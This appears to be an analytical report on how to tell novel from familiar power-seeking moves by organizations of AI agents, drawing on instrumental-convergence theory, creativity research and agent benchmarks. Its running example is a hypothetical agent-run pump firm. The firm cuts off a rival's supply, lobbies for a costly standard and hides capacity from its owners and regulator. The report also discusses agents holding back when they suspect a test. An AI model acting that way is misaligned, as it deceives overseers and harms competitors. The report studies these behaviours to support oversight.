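# Distinguishing novel from familiar instrumental moves in organizations of AI agents

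## The question and the terms it needs

An AI organization is a group of AI agents that divide up a piece of work. Developers already use such groups for research, software engineering, data analysis and customer service. Like a company, an AI organization can gain influence over its surroundings. It may do so by a step that everyone recognises, such as buying a supplier, or by one that nobody thought to look for. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a purchase that no agent in the organization has made before may still be common in the industry.

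*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organization as a system of language-model agents that take on different roles, communicate with one another and work together towards a common goal. An agent here is a single language model prompted to take on a role, so copies of one model can fill every role. In the consultancy that Shen and colleagues built, managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails to produce a single proposal.

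Members of an AI organization share a common goal, so agents that compete with each other are not an AI organization, however much they communicate. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes the same distinction in defining a society, whose members must have their own objectives and be able to pursue them even against the wider system. A planner, an executor and a reviewer writing code together are therefore not a society. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a community of 25 agents that competed for resources, and saw individual agents deceive others and seek power after the researchers changed the agents' values. An observer of such a community can identify the agent that is seeking power, but an AI organization may have no such agent.

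Suppose five agents run a firm that makes industrial pumps, with one agent each for purchasing, contracts, finance, public affairs and reporting. The owners have given all five the same goal, to increase the firm's share of the pump market. Over a year the firm makes three moves. It buys the foundry that is a rival's only source of pump casings. It asks the safety regulator to adopt a costly leak-testing standard that it can afford but smaller makers cannot. It reports less production capacity than it has, leaving it room to expand that neither its owners nor the regulator knows about.

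### Instrumental convergence and power-seeking

Each of these is an instrumental move, an action the firm takes for what it makes possible later and not for its own sake. Some theorists have long expected capable AI agents to make many such moves, whatever the agents ultimately want. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known advocates are Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to make paperclips both do better with money, information and continued existence. Many of these shared means are forms of power, hence the prediction that agents with very different goals will seek power.

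In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tried to make that prediction exact. He models a rational agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain probability distributions over those outcomes, and it has more power where that range is wider. If one option leaves open every distribution that another does, plus others, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first, since it can lose nothing by doing so and may gain. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, as it might when an agent gets more of an all-purpose resource like money, an agent with any preferences at all will almost surely choose the option with the wider range.

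Most real choices, however, close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can both cover every pair of options and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with anything except one disaster will choose the first option and rule out the disaster, because this guarantees a good outcome, whereas the second option would give it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares for only one outcome will choose the second option, because this gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Whichever option is ranked as conferring more power, the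 ranking will fail to predict one of these choices.

The difficulty shrinks for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It matters more in a world of many agents with limited power, such as the pump firm's. Buying the foundry ties up cash that could have paid for a new factory, so anyone who claims that the purchase increased the firm's power has to specify which outcomes the firm can now bring about that it couldn't before.

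A power-seeking move is an instrumental move that widens the range of outcomes an agent or organization can bring about, often but not always by narrowing the range open to others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without having taken that power from the others. When the parties want different things and will not defer, as with the pump firm and its rival, one side's gain in power is at least partly the other's loss.

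Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that arguments of this kind can support fears of catastrophe. He points out that the usual statement of the thesis conflates the claim that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The catastrophic version of the thesis requires the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

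Thorstad also disputes the best-known mathematical defence, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that if one shuffles the rewards an agent attaches to different states of the world, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour a state with more options as favour one with fewer. Shutdown leads to no other state, so relatively few versions favour it. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not a lucky exception merely because swapping the two values would produce a robber. Designers could also reverse the count by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The same reasoning would then predict that most agents would go there and stay.

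These objections are strongest against forecasts about superintelligent machines with unknown goals. They are weaker in the case of the pump firm, because its owners chose its goal and control over a rival's supplies is plainly useful for gaining market share. But Thorstad's distinction still means we can't infer that the agents will do something just because it would help the firm. Their training may restrain them, as scruples restrain most people who could use more money.

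### Power without a power-seeker

The foundry purchase could happen without any of the five agents wanting power. The purchasing agent, whose task is to keep casings cheap and deliveries reliable, finds that the foundry is for sale and recommends buying it. The finance agent checks the price against the expected savings and approves. The contracts agent follows a routine, which is a recurring pattern of action that an organization carries out without designing it afresh. In this case, it applies the firm's standard supply terms, which give the firm first call on a supplier's output. By doing their jobs, the agents cut off the rival's supply of casings, and none of them needed to know that the rival depended on the foundry. A rule against harming competitors might not have helped, because the narrowly tasked agents in Shen and colleagues' transcripts tended to drop constraints that nobody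 had written into their sub-task.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the general case emergent agency. It may make little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behavior very well. They suggest that a group of moderation bots on a social network could similarly shift users' political views in a systematic way, even though each bot only filters unwanted content or increases engagement. A collective could also benefit from seeking power even when none of its members would. They acknowledged that this was speculative and that, in early 2025, they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to fully automated corporations, which might have motives different from those of the agents inside them.

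This report needs a way to tell whether an organization has a goal or just got lucky. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, including after someone intervenes on its parts. Its simplest example is the actor-critic system, a common machine learning design in which the actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly and the critic tries to predict reward accurately. Neither part is maximizing reward, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent description is a faithful simplification of the two-part one. The single-agent description also captures the whole system's incentive to manipulate its surroundings. An analysis of the parts misses this incentive because neither part appears to have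 it.

Whether a group behaves like an agent depends a great deal on how it combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that the levels would stay the same, this method cut the error by 88.6% when countries followed the median vote, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, components cannot form an agent, except in a trivial sense, if their policies stay fixed however the rest of the system changes.

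This suggests testing whether the pump firm would have bought the foundry just as readily if the rival had a second source of casings. If so, the aim of weakening the rival doesn't help predict the purchase, and the gain in power was a by-product. If the firm's interest in the foundry instead rises and falls with the rival's dependence on it, there is a case for calling the firm itself a power-seeker, whatever its individual agents intend. The purchase is a power-seeking move either way, because the definition depends on how a move affects the range of outcomes and not on the firm's aim, which is harder to determine.

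### New to whom?

Research on creativity already has terms for describing novelty. Simonton's *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* reports that by far the most common definition requires a creative idea to be both new and useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on creativity explains that novelty alone is not enough, because something can be new and worthless. The philosopher Margaret Boden also requires the idea to be surprising.

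All of this applies to power-seeking moves if the terms are used carefully. "Useful" has to mean useful to the organization, without implying approval. If the pump firm bought a bankrupt circus, the move would be new and surprising but would probably not increase the firm's power. Surprise depends on the observer, since a move may surprise the owners but seem obvious to the purchasing agent.

Newness is also relative. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, from one that is also new in history. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, she gives the example of a girl who comes up with an image Shakespeare had already used, and who has still been creative even though she has added nothing to literature.

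An organization of agents needs more than these two settings. The reference class of a move is the agent, organization, model family or history relative to which someone calls it new. Buying the foundry might be new to the purchasing agent, to the firm, or to every agent built on the same model, but it is not new in the history of business. Two people who disagree about whether the purchase was new may have different reference classes in mind.

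The distinction matters first for oversight. An overseer who watches only for known patterns, such as purchases that give the firm control of a sole supplier, will miss a move that matches none of them. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on emergent behaviour. Some detection methods measure a behaviour that the researcher has named in advance, so they can't find one that nobody has thought of. Others look for differences between what the parts do and what the whole does, but they need a lot of computation, and in early 2025 nobody had convincingly shown that they were useful in practice.

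Novelty also affects whom people blame. People easily take a new and effective move as a sign that something planned it. Boden recalls that the chess program Deep Blue once combined moves in a way that seemed so unlike a computer that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, accused the scientists behind it of cheating. Kasparov took the novelty as evidence of human help, but the program had come up with the combination itself. An investigator could make the same mistake about the pump firm and conclude from a surprising move that one of its agents had schemed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and think a move is innocent because it is very familiar, as when a firm buys a foundry to cut off a rival's supply of parts.

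There are three obvious ways to distinguish new moves from familiar ones. Under the repertoire criterion, a move is new if no agent in the organization already had it in its repertoire, which is the set of moves the agent already makes, or would readily make, in that kind of situation. Under the chain criterion, a move is new if it has a long causal chain, which is the sequence of intermediate effects between the move and the gain in power it brings. Under the domain criterion, a move is new if it has cross-domain reach, which is the use of means from one field of activity, such as politics, to change what is possible in another, such as a market. On a fourth view, a move is new if the organization is making it for the first time, even if every agent in it knows the move well.

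## The view that a new move is one no agent could already make

The repertoire criterion is the closest of the three to ordinary speech. People say someone came up with an idea when it was not what that person would have done anyway. By that standard, the pump firm came up with something new if none of its five agents would have done it anyway.

Developers can also apply this criterion before anything has happened, by putting an agent in the situation and watching whether it makes the move. Checking whether a move has a long causal chain requires tracing its effects, which may take years to appear.

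The best argument for the criterion is that it picks out the cases in which testing the agents individually does not predict what the organization will do. If a developer tests each of the five agents alone and none tries to cut off a rival's supplies, the developer may conclude that the firm won't either. That conclusion is wrong if the firm makes the move even though no agent already had it. The criterion also helps find the cause. If the purchasing agent already had the move, retraining that agent might stop it, but if no agent had it, the cause is more likely to be the situation or how the agents work together.

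This view depends on what "could" means. In one sense, an agent could always make any move it goes on to make. If the purchasing agent recommends buying the foundry on Monday, it could presumably have done so on Sunday. In this sense, nothing an agent does by itself would ever be new to it. The criterion therefore needs a narrower sense of "could", and there are three candidates.

### A list, a grammar or a probability

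On the list reading, an agent's repertoire is the set of moves it has made before. Suppose the purchasing agent has bought steel, bearings and a lathe, but never a company, and the other four agents buy nothing. Buying the foundry is then new. This reading is easy to apply if the firm keeps good logs, but the answer depends on how specifically the moves are described. Buying the foundry is old if it is described as "buying something the firm needs" and new if it is described as "buying a company". With a specific enough description, every move is new, including this week's order of steel.

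On the grammar reading, an agent's repertoire is everything it can put together from moves it knows, just as a speaker can form sentences that nobody has spoken before. Pentland and Rueter (1994), in *Organizational Routines as Grammars of Action*, applied this idea to office work. They analysed 168 service interactions in a unit whose work involved too many exceptions and interruptions to count as routine under any traditional definition. Most of the interactions still followed a repetitive pattern, so Pentland and Rueter treated a routine as a set of possible performances that a grammar can describe, rather than one fixed sequence. Pentland's *Grammatical Models of Organizational Processes* (1995) specifies that such a grammar contains a lexicon of elementary actions, also called moves, and the ways they can combine into a process.

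The pump firm's lexicon might include finding a seller, valuing an asset, agreeing a price, getting approval, signing a contract and applying the standard supply terms. If nothing in the firm's rules limits the asset to materials and machines, the agents can buy a foundry by the same steps they use to buy a lathe. The purchase is new on the list reading, because no agent has made it before, but not on the grammar reading. The rival's dependence on the foundry doesn't change the steps, so it doesn't make the purchase new on the grammar reading.

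The grammar reading is right that a new combination of old steps is not always an invention, but it includes far too many combinations in the agents' repertoire. Twenty elementary moves can form 64 million different six-step sequences. If the rules exclude 99% of them, 640,000 remain, and the agents would never try most of these.

On the probability reading, whether an agent could already make a move depends on how likely it is to make that move in a given kind of situation. If the purchasing agent recommends buying the foundry nine times out of ten, the purchase is in its repertoire. If it does so once in a thousand times, the purchase is barely in its repertoire, and there is no sharp boundary between the two cases. Nobody can tell whether the purchase is new by inspecting it, because the answer depends on how likely these particular agents were to make it.

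In *Nineteenth-Century Origins of Our Twentieth-Century Collective-Action Repertoire*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (1981) used "repertoire" in roughly this sense to describe protest, and distinguished several versions of the idea. In the weakest, the word is a metaphor that reminds us that forms of protest recur and people recognise them. In the strongest, protesters choose deliberately among well-defined alternatives. Tilly adopted an intermediate version, in which protesters' experience and the authorities' strategies together make a few forms of action more feasible, attractive and frequent than many others that could serve the same interests.

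In *Contentious Performances* (2008), Tilly describes three protests in London on 9 May 1768. Watermen asked the Lord Mayor to support their complaint, a crowd carried a gallows with a boot hanging from it (a pun on the name of Lord Bute, the king's adviser), and hatters refused to work until their wages rose. In 1834, opponents of the grain tariff held an indoor meeting with a chairman and a petition to Parliament. Tilly argues that people learn a limited repertoire of ways to make claims and mostly stick to it. Armed insurrection was technically possible throughout this period, but it was not part of Londoners' repertoire.

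Tilly's account adds two points that matter for AI agents. People can add a form of protest to their repertoire by learning what others have done, and a form can fall out of a repertoire and later return. Attacks on strikebreakers and employers' premises were once a standard part of local strikes. When workers in Sheffield and Manchester still used them in the 1860s, the attacks seemed more outrageous because they were outdated. Some moves by AI organizations may likewise be startling because they are old and have fallen out of use.

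### Boden's impossibility test

Boden set a stricter standard in *The Creative Mind* (1990), where an idea counts as creative only if the existing rules could not have produced it. *The paradox resolved?* quotes her statement that to call an idea creative, "one must identify the generative principles with respect to which it is ..." Her favourite example was the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists at the time thought of such molecules as chains, and rearranging a chain without joining its ends will never produce a ring.

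The foundry purchase fails this test because the firm's ordinary purchasing steps are enough to produce it. Hiring away the foundry's only skilled mould-makers instead would pass, because none of the five agents handles recruitment and so no combination of their existing steps includes hiring anyone. It would pass even though human firms often poach each other's staff. If the owners had given the firm a sixth agent to recruit engineers, the same move would have failed. The test therefore depends heavily on which rules one writes down, and a move passes easily if the rules are narrow enough.

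In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) tried to state Boden's theory formally and found a related weakness. He separated the rules that determine what belongs to a field from the technique a particular creator uses to search it. An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules for harmonising a chorale in the style of Bach, but the organist can do it at sight and the beginner struggles. An idea can satisfy all the rules of the field and still be out of reach of one creator's technique.

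This can easily happen in the pump firm. Suppose the purchasing agent searches for acquisitions only among the firm's own suppliers, and the foundry has never supplied the firm. The rules permit buying the foundry and the agent knows every step, but however long it searches, it will never consider the foundry. If someone gives the agent a trade directory, it can find the purchase without any change to the rules of business. Wiggins notes that an outsider often could not tell a change of technique from a change of rules, and concludes that Boden's boundary between exploring a space of ideas and transforming it is ill-defined. He adds that finding an obscure idea within the rules may be a greater achievement than changing the rules to admit one more idea.

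Boden's test thus depends too much on the choice of rules to be a general definition of a new move. Wiggins's distinction is more useful to an investigator, who can often tell from an agent's logs where it looked and work out what it could not have found there.

### Simonton's measure

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has proposed a formula that combines the probability of an idea with its usefulness and with what its creator knew in advance. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines the creativity of an idea, for the person who has it, as

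c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability that the person generates the idea, u is how useful the idea is, and v is how well the person knew its usefulness beforehand. All three range from 0 to 1. Simonton calls 1 − p originality and 1 − v surprise. The formula multiplies originality, usefulness and surprise, so an idea that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. The bankrupt circus would therefore score close to zero.

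Suppose the purchasing agent proposes buying the foundry in nine cases out of ten and can predict very well how much the purchase would help. With p = 0.9, u = 0.8 and v = 0.9, the score is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008. A firm in the same position uses a different model, which proposes the purchase in one case out of twenty and can predict little of what it would achieve. With p = 0.05, u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684. Both firms gain the same advantage from buying the foundry, but the second purchase scores about 85 times higher.

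The term for prior knowledge, v, separates two kinds of agent that otherwise look alike. An agent might know exactly what control of the foundry would do to the rival but rarely propose the purchase, because its training discourages harming competitors. With p = 0.05, u = 0.8 and v = 0.9, the score is only 0.076. Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* (2021) calls the extreme version of this case irrational suppression, and observes that without v it would be indistinguishable from a creative idea. In an AI agent the suppression may not be irrational, since the developers may have intended it. But the agent already has the idea, and a change of instructions might be enough to make it propose the purchase.

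A single score can still mislead, because two agents that an overseer would want to treat very differently can score almost the same. Suppose an agent buys any supplier that comes up for sale, with no idea that this might weaken a rival. With p = 0.9, u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, it scores 0.072, almost the same as the restrained agent, which understands the move but holds back. It is therefore better to report p, u and v separately than to rely on their product.

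The formula also needs two changes before it can be applied to an AI organization. Simonton's p describes how soon an idea occurs to one person. It is 1 for an idea that comes at once, about 0.5 for one that takes an hour or two of hard work, and 0 for one that comes only after a period of incubation. For an AI agent, the natural substitute is the share of runs in which it makes the move, which measures frequency rather than speed. The formula also applies to one mind, whereas the firm has five agents. Under the repertoire criterion, a move is familiar if any agent already had it, so the right figure is the highest p among the five. If the purchasing agent would propose the purchase 90% of the time and the others never would, the average is 18%, even though the move is not new to the agents.

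The value of v is harder to observe. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) suggest assessing an idea's usefulness before and after it plays out, and using the change to measure what someone has learned. A developer could similarly ask each agent to predict what buying the foundry would achieve, then compare the prediction with the outcome of a simulation. A large error would indicate that the agent did not know what the move would achieve.

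### Estimating absence by repeated runs

Language models usually give varied answers to the same prompt, so one run reveals little about what an agent would do. To estimate p, a developer can run the purchasing agent many times, starting afresh each time, with the briefing, goals and tools it has in the firm but none of its colleagues' proposals. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as the move, since "recommends buying a foundry" and "recommends buying a foundry because a rival depends on it" will produce different counts.

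An agent that never makes the move in 50 runs might still make it in others. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of seeing no cases in 50 independent runs would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 4.5%. Seeing none therefore rules out rates above roughly 6% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of runs, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

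Low rates matter because a working agent may face the same situation many times. An agent with a true rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of getting through a 50-run test without making the move, and a 92% chance of making it at least once in its next 50 opportunities. When it does, its owners may think the move is new, although the agent is no more likely to make it than before.

Testing all five agents does not require a stricter standard for each. If each agent completes 50 runs and none makes the move, the chance that at least one of the five would make it on a given occasion is also below about 6%, provided they act independently. Copies of one model may not, because they tend to produce the same ideas and have the same blind spots.

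The larger problem is that zero occurrences can have several explanations. The agent may not have thought of the move, may have thought of it and rejected it, or may have held back because it suspected a test. More runs under the same conditions will not separate these possibilities, but different questions can help. If the agent never proposes the purchase but accurately explains its effects when someone describes it, the agent has the knowledge and lacks only the inclination. If it readily picks the purchase from a list of options, the original briefing may not have brought it to mind.

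### Measurements on language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to measure novelty in AI agents that work on a problem over many steps. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave agents ten machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. In the main comparison, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and on the smaller open model Qwen3-32B each ran eight times per task. Each run was limited to eight hours and ten complete attempts.

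The researchers measured novelty in two ways. They compared an attempt with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, using a scale from 0, for a routine change such as adjusting a setting, to 4, for a transformation of the approach. Three people rated 300 attempts this way, and GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73. To compare attempts with earlier human work, they collected between 877 and 3,747 public solutions for each task. A program found the human solutions most similar to the agent's, and GPT-5 rated how different the agent's approach was from them, again from 0 to 4.

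GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 for historical novelty, against 0.74 for solutions by people who had won gold medals. Qwen3-32B scored 0.84 in the same setup, which was statistically indistinguishable from the gold medallists. Novelty and success went together among the human medallists, whose silver-medal solutions averaged 0.52 and bronze 0.29, but novelty did not bring the agents success. Only 21.25% of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough to win any medal. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 attempts that combined very high novelty with very low performance. In 87% of them the agent went on refining the same approach, and the median improvement was zero.

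One of their checks shows that an agent can score high on novelty by doing something irrelevant. They took competent solutions to one competition and scored them as if the agents had written them for another. These solutions averaged 2.39, far above any agent working on the right task. GPT-5 scored well below that level, which suggests that its unusual solutions were at least aimed at the problem. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at making unusual approaches work.

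Both measures use the list reading. They compare an attempt with what the agent has done in the current run or with what people have published, and neither estimates how likely the agent was to produce it. With only eight runs per task, the study could hardly have shown that an approach was outside a model's repertoire, since zero occurrences in eight runs are compatible with a true rate of about 31%. Bhushan and colleagues also assume that whatever is new to the human record must be new to the agent. This does not follow on the probability reading, because a model might produce in nearly every run a solution that no person has ever posted.

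Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, come closer to the probability reading, because they compare a model's answers with what the model normally produces. They trained one model to write a short text, called a primer, to guide a second, unchanged model's answer to a particular prompt. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and counted those that were good, distinct from one another and different from the usual answers. Priming produced an average of 22.8 such responses, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the responding model directly. The primers also worked on four commercial models not used in training, increasing the number of distinct responses by 4.5 to 10 times.

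A short text made the same model produce several times as many different ideas, so its repertoire depends strongly on what it reads. That makes it hard to estimate from repeated runs whether a move is absent. An agent in an organization reads its colleagues' messages all day, and some of those messages may have the same effect as the short text. Fifty runs without them measure only what the agent does alone under one briefing, so the developer would need to vary the briefing widely before saying that a move is outside the agent's repertoire.

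### Do models already have every business move?

The most serious objection to the repertoire criterion is that it may never apply. Large language models learn from text that includes business histories, court cases, management textbooks and newspapers. If that training gives them every move that companies have recorded, then the agents could already make the foundry purchase, set the leak-testing standard and understate capacity, along with nearly anything else the firm might do. Albalak and colleagues argue similarly about creativity in general, saying that as models absorb more information, the gap between what is new to a model and what is new to humanity shrinks.

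The objection succeeds on the grammar reading, because a model that has read about mergers, supply contracts and competition lawsuits has all the pieces it needs to put together the foundry purchase. It also succeeds on the list reading if the list includes what the agent has learned from others' experience, as Tilly's account of repertoires would suggest. If the list includes only what the agent itself has done, the objection fails, but then a newly deployed agent has an empty repertoire and its first purchase order counts as an innovation.

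The probability reading still holds, because a model can know about a move without being inclined to make it. Albalak and colleagues' own work supports this distinction. They report that models tend to give the same handful of ideas with small variations in phrasing, even across different model families, which would be hard to explain if everything in the training data were equally available. Their primers drew many more ideas out of unmodified models, so the models could already produce those ideas but were unlikely to. Even if the training data cover nearly all of recorded history, an idea in them can therefore still be new relative to a model's usual behaviour.

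A model's general knowledge also leaves out the particular facts that make a move valuable. The purchasing agent may know that companies sometimes buy suppliers to weaken competitors, but it can't know from its training that the foundry is the rival's only source of casings if nobody has published that. In Simonton's terms, v may be high for the general strategy and low for the actual purchase. Recorded business history also contains little about moves that only AI organizations can make, such as using copies of one negotiator to run ten thousand negotiations at once.

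The objection does limit what the criterion can establish. For conventional business moves, "no agent could already make it" will almost never be literally true of a capable model. A developer can hope to show only that no agent was likely to make the move under the conditions tested, and changing the prompt can overturn that weaker claim.

### New results and new methods

"New" can describe either what an agent achieves or how it does so, and an agent can manage one without the other. In one run that Bhushan and colleagues describe, a GPT-5 agent classifying diseases of cassava leaves used a new method but achieved nothing new. It began with a conventional approach, but its fourth attempt earned the highest possible score for historical novelty. The agent then kept refining the new approach without meaningful improvement, and its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row.

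Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament is a contrasting case. Simonton recounts that a filament had to meet several requirements, such as durability, and that the ones Edison tested often failed at least one. Testing one more filament was a familiar step, so under the grammar reading even the successful test was not new. Under the probability reading, the answer depends on how the move is described, because Edison was almost certain to test another filament but may have been unlikely to pick any particular material.

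Mathematics is a harder case for the grammar reading. Bhushan and colleagues cite an August 2026 OpenAI report that an internal version of its model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

If the grammar reading is broad enough, even the solution to an open problem does not count as new. Every line of a formal proof follows from fixed rules of inference, so if a repertoire contains everything those rules allow, the proof was already in every logician's repertoire. A definition of a repertoire that denies the novelty of such a discovery is too broad to be useful.

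The probability reading fits the case better. If many mathematicians have tried and failed to prove a result, the probability that any one of them would find the proof in a given attempt must be low. For a particular model, it may be much higher. A proof can therefore be new to the field, but researchers would need to run the same model on the problem many more times to learn how new the proof was to the model.

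The pump firm could also achieve something unprecedented by familiar means. If its agents used their ordinary purchasing routine to buy every foundry in the country, no step would be new to any of them, but the firm might gain control over its rivals that no pump maker has had before.

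## The view that a new move is one with a long causal chain

The pump firm would have to make hundreds of ordinary purchases to buy every foundry in the country, and most of the gain in power might come only with the last few. Under the chain criterion, a move is new if its first step is far removed from the gain. Far-sighted moves do impress people. Buying an unprofitable mine to gain a hold over a rival in five years seems more inventive than cutting prices to win customers next week, which firms do routinely.

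### The case from foresight and search

Agents that learn from results tend to repeat an action when a gain soon follows it. A gain that comes much later reinforces the action less, because many other actions in between could have caused it. The first time agents carry out a chain of actions, the final gain can't have reinforced the early steps, because it hasn't happened yet. If five steps cost money and only the sixth brings a gain, the obvious explanation for why the agents kept going through the first five is that something foresaw the gain.

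AI developers face a version of this problem in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. This method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage of tests by the AI evaluation organization METR. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

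The number of possible sequences also grows very quickly with length. An agent with b options at each of d steps faces b to the power d sequences, so 10 options over 6 steps give a million. If only one sequence gives the firm control over its rival's supplies, agents choosing at random would find it once in a million attempts, or once in ten million if there were a seventh step. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a long chain that succeeds, and so is habit, unless the agents' habits happen to favour the right option at every step. The agents more likely worked the chain out, which is a good reason to call it new.

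The one-in-a-million figure assumes that only one sequence works. If 1,000 of the million sequences would increase the firm's power in some way, a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a firm that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An investigator who considers only the sequence that worked will greatly underestimate how likely the firm was to find one.

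### Long chains that follow a simple rule

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, gives the solution in three steps: move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. The player moves the smaller stack by applying the same rule. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so D disks take 2^D − 1 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

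A player never has more than three legal moves, but with three options at each of 1,023 steps, the number of possible sequences has 489 digits. Anyone who knows the rule can ignore nearly all of them. The search is also manageable without the rule, because ten disks have only 59,049 legal arrangements, and a computer that records which ones it has visited can search them all very quickly. Counting sequences exaggerates the difficulty whenever many of them lead to the same few situations.

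Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language-model agents solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The best models of the time could rarely get beyond five or six disks when they had to produce the whole solution themselves. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each agent the strategy and a single step to carry out. Several agents voted on every step until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes, k. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

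1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, agents would solve even the 10-disk puzzle only about once in 29,000 attempts. If the winning answer needed a four-vote lead, they would solve the 20-disk puzzle about 99% of the time. The real system finished all the moves without an error, and relatively small models were enough.

The length of this chain tested the agents' reliability rather than their inventiveness. The researchers had planned the steps in the strategy they supplied, so no agent had to look beyond its own step. The pump firm could carry out a very long chain in the same way if its instructions contained the right rule.

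### Move 37

A surprising move can also be very short. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played in that kind of position. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from records of human games, and it estimated the chance that a human would make this move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

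AlphaGo's move 37 stood out from the moves around it because of its low probability, not the length of its causal chain. The move can be described by a single coordinate, so its chain has a length of one unless later consequences count. A defender of the chain criterion could count them, arguing that the move's benefits emerged over the remaining 174 moves of the game and that nobody watching could see them yet. But then all the early moves in a game of Go would have long chains, and length couldn't distinguish the startling one from the ordinary ones. AlphaGo's previous move, which nobody remembers, was even further from the end of the game.

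One could instead count only the consequences that AlphaGo had to work out. It searched ahead, but it judged the positions it reached partly with a second neural network, which had learned to estimate the winner from the position alone, summarizing the rest of the game in one number. A program can therefore choose a move for its distant effects without reasoning through the long causal chain that leads to them.

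The 1 in 10,000 figure is also an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose move 37. The move was new relative to human play, but AlphaGo chose it after searching and might well have chosen it again in the same position.

### How long is a step?

The length of a chain depends on what counts as one step. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave a standard account of this in their reinforcement learning paper *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). They use the term "option" for a temporally extended action, and define it by the situations in which an agent can start it, the policy the agent follows while it lasts, and the condition for stopping. Options include picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city, as well as a muscle twitch, which lasts a single step.

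One of their test cases is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. An agent that can only move from cell to cell has to plan its route cell by cell. If it also has an option for reaching each hallway, it can plan room by room. The route is no shorter, but the agent makes far fewer decisions.

The same is true of the foundry purchase, which takes six steps from finding a seller to applying the standard supply terms. If the agents choose among 10 options at each step, there are a million possible sequences. If the firm already has one routine for the first three steps and another for the last three, and the agents choose among 10 routines each time, there are only 100, though the purchase has the same effects.

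In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a language model solves the Tower of Hanoi by replacing an instruction to move a stack with three smaller instructions, then breaking those down in turn. The 10-disk solution has three steps at the top level and 1,023 at the bottom, and neither count is more correct.

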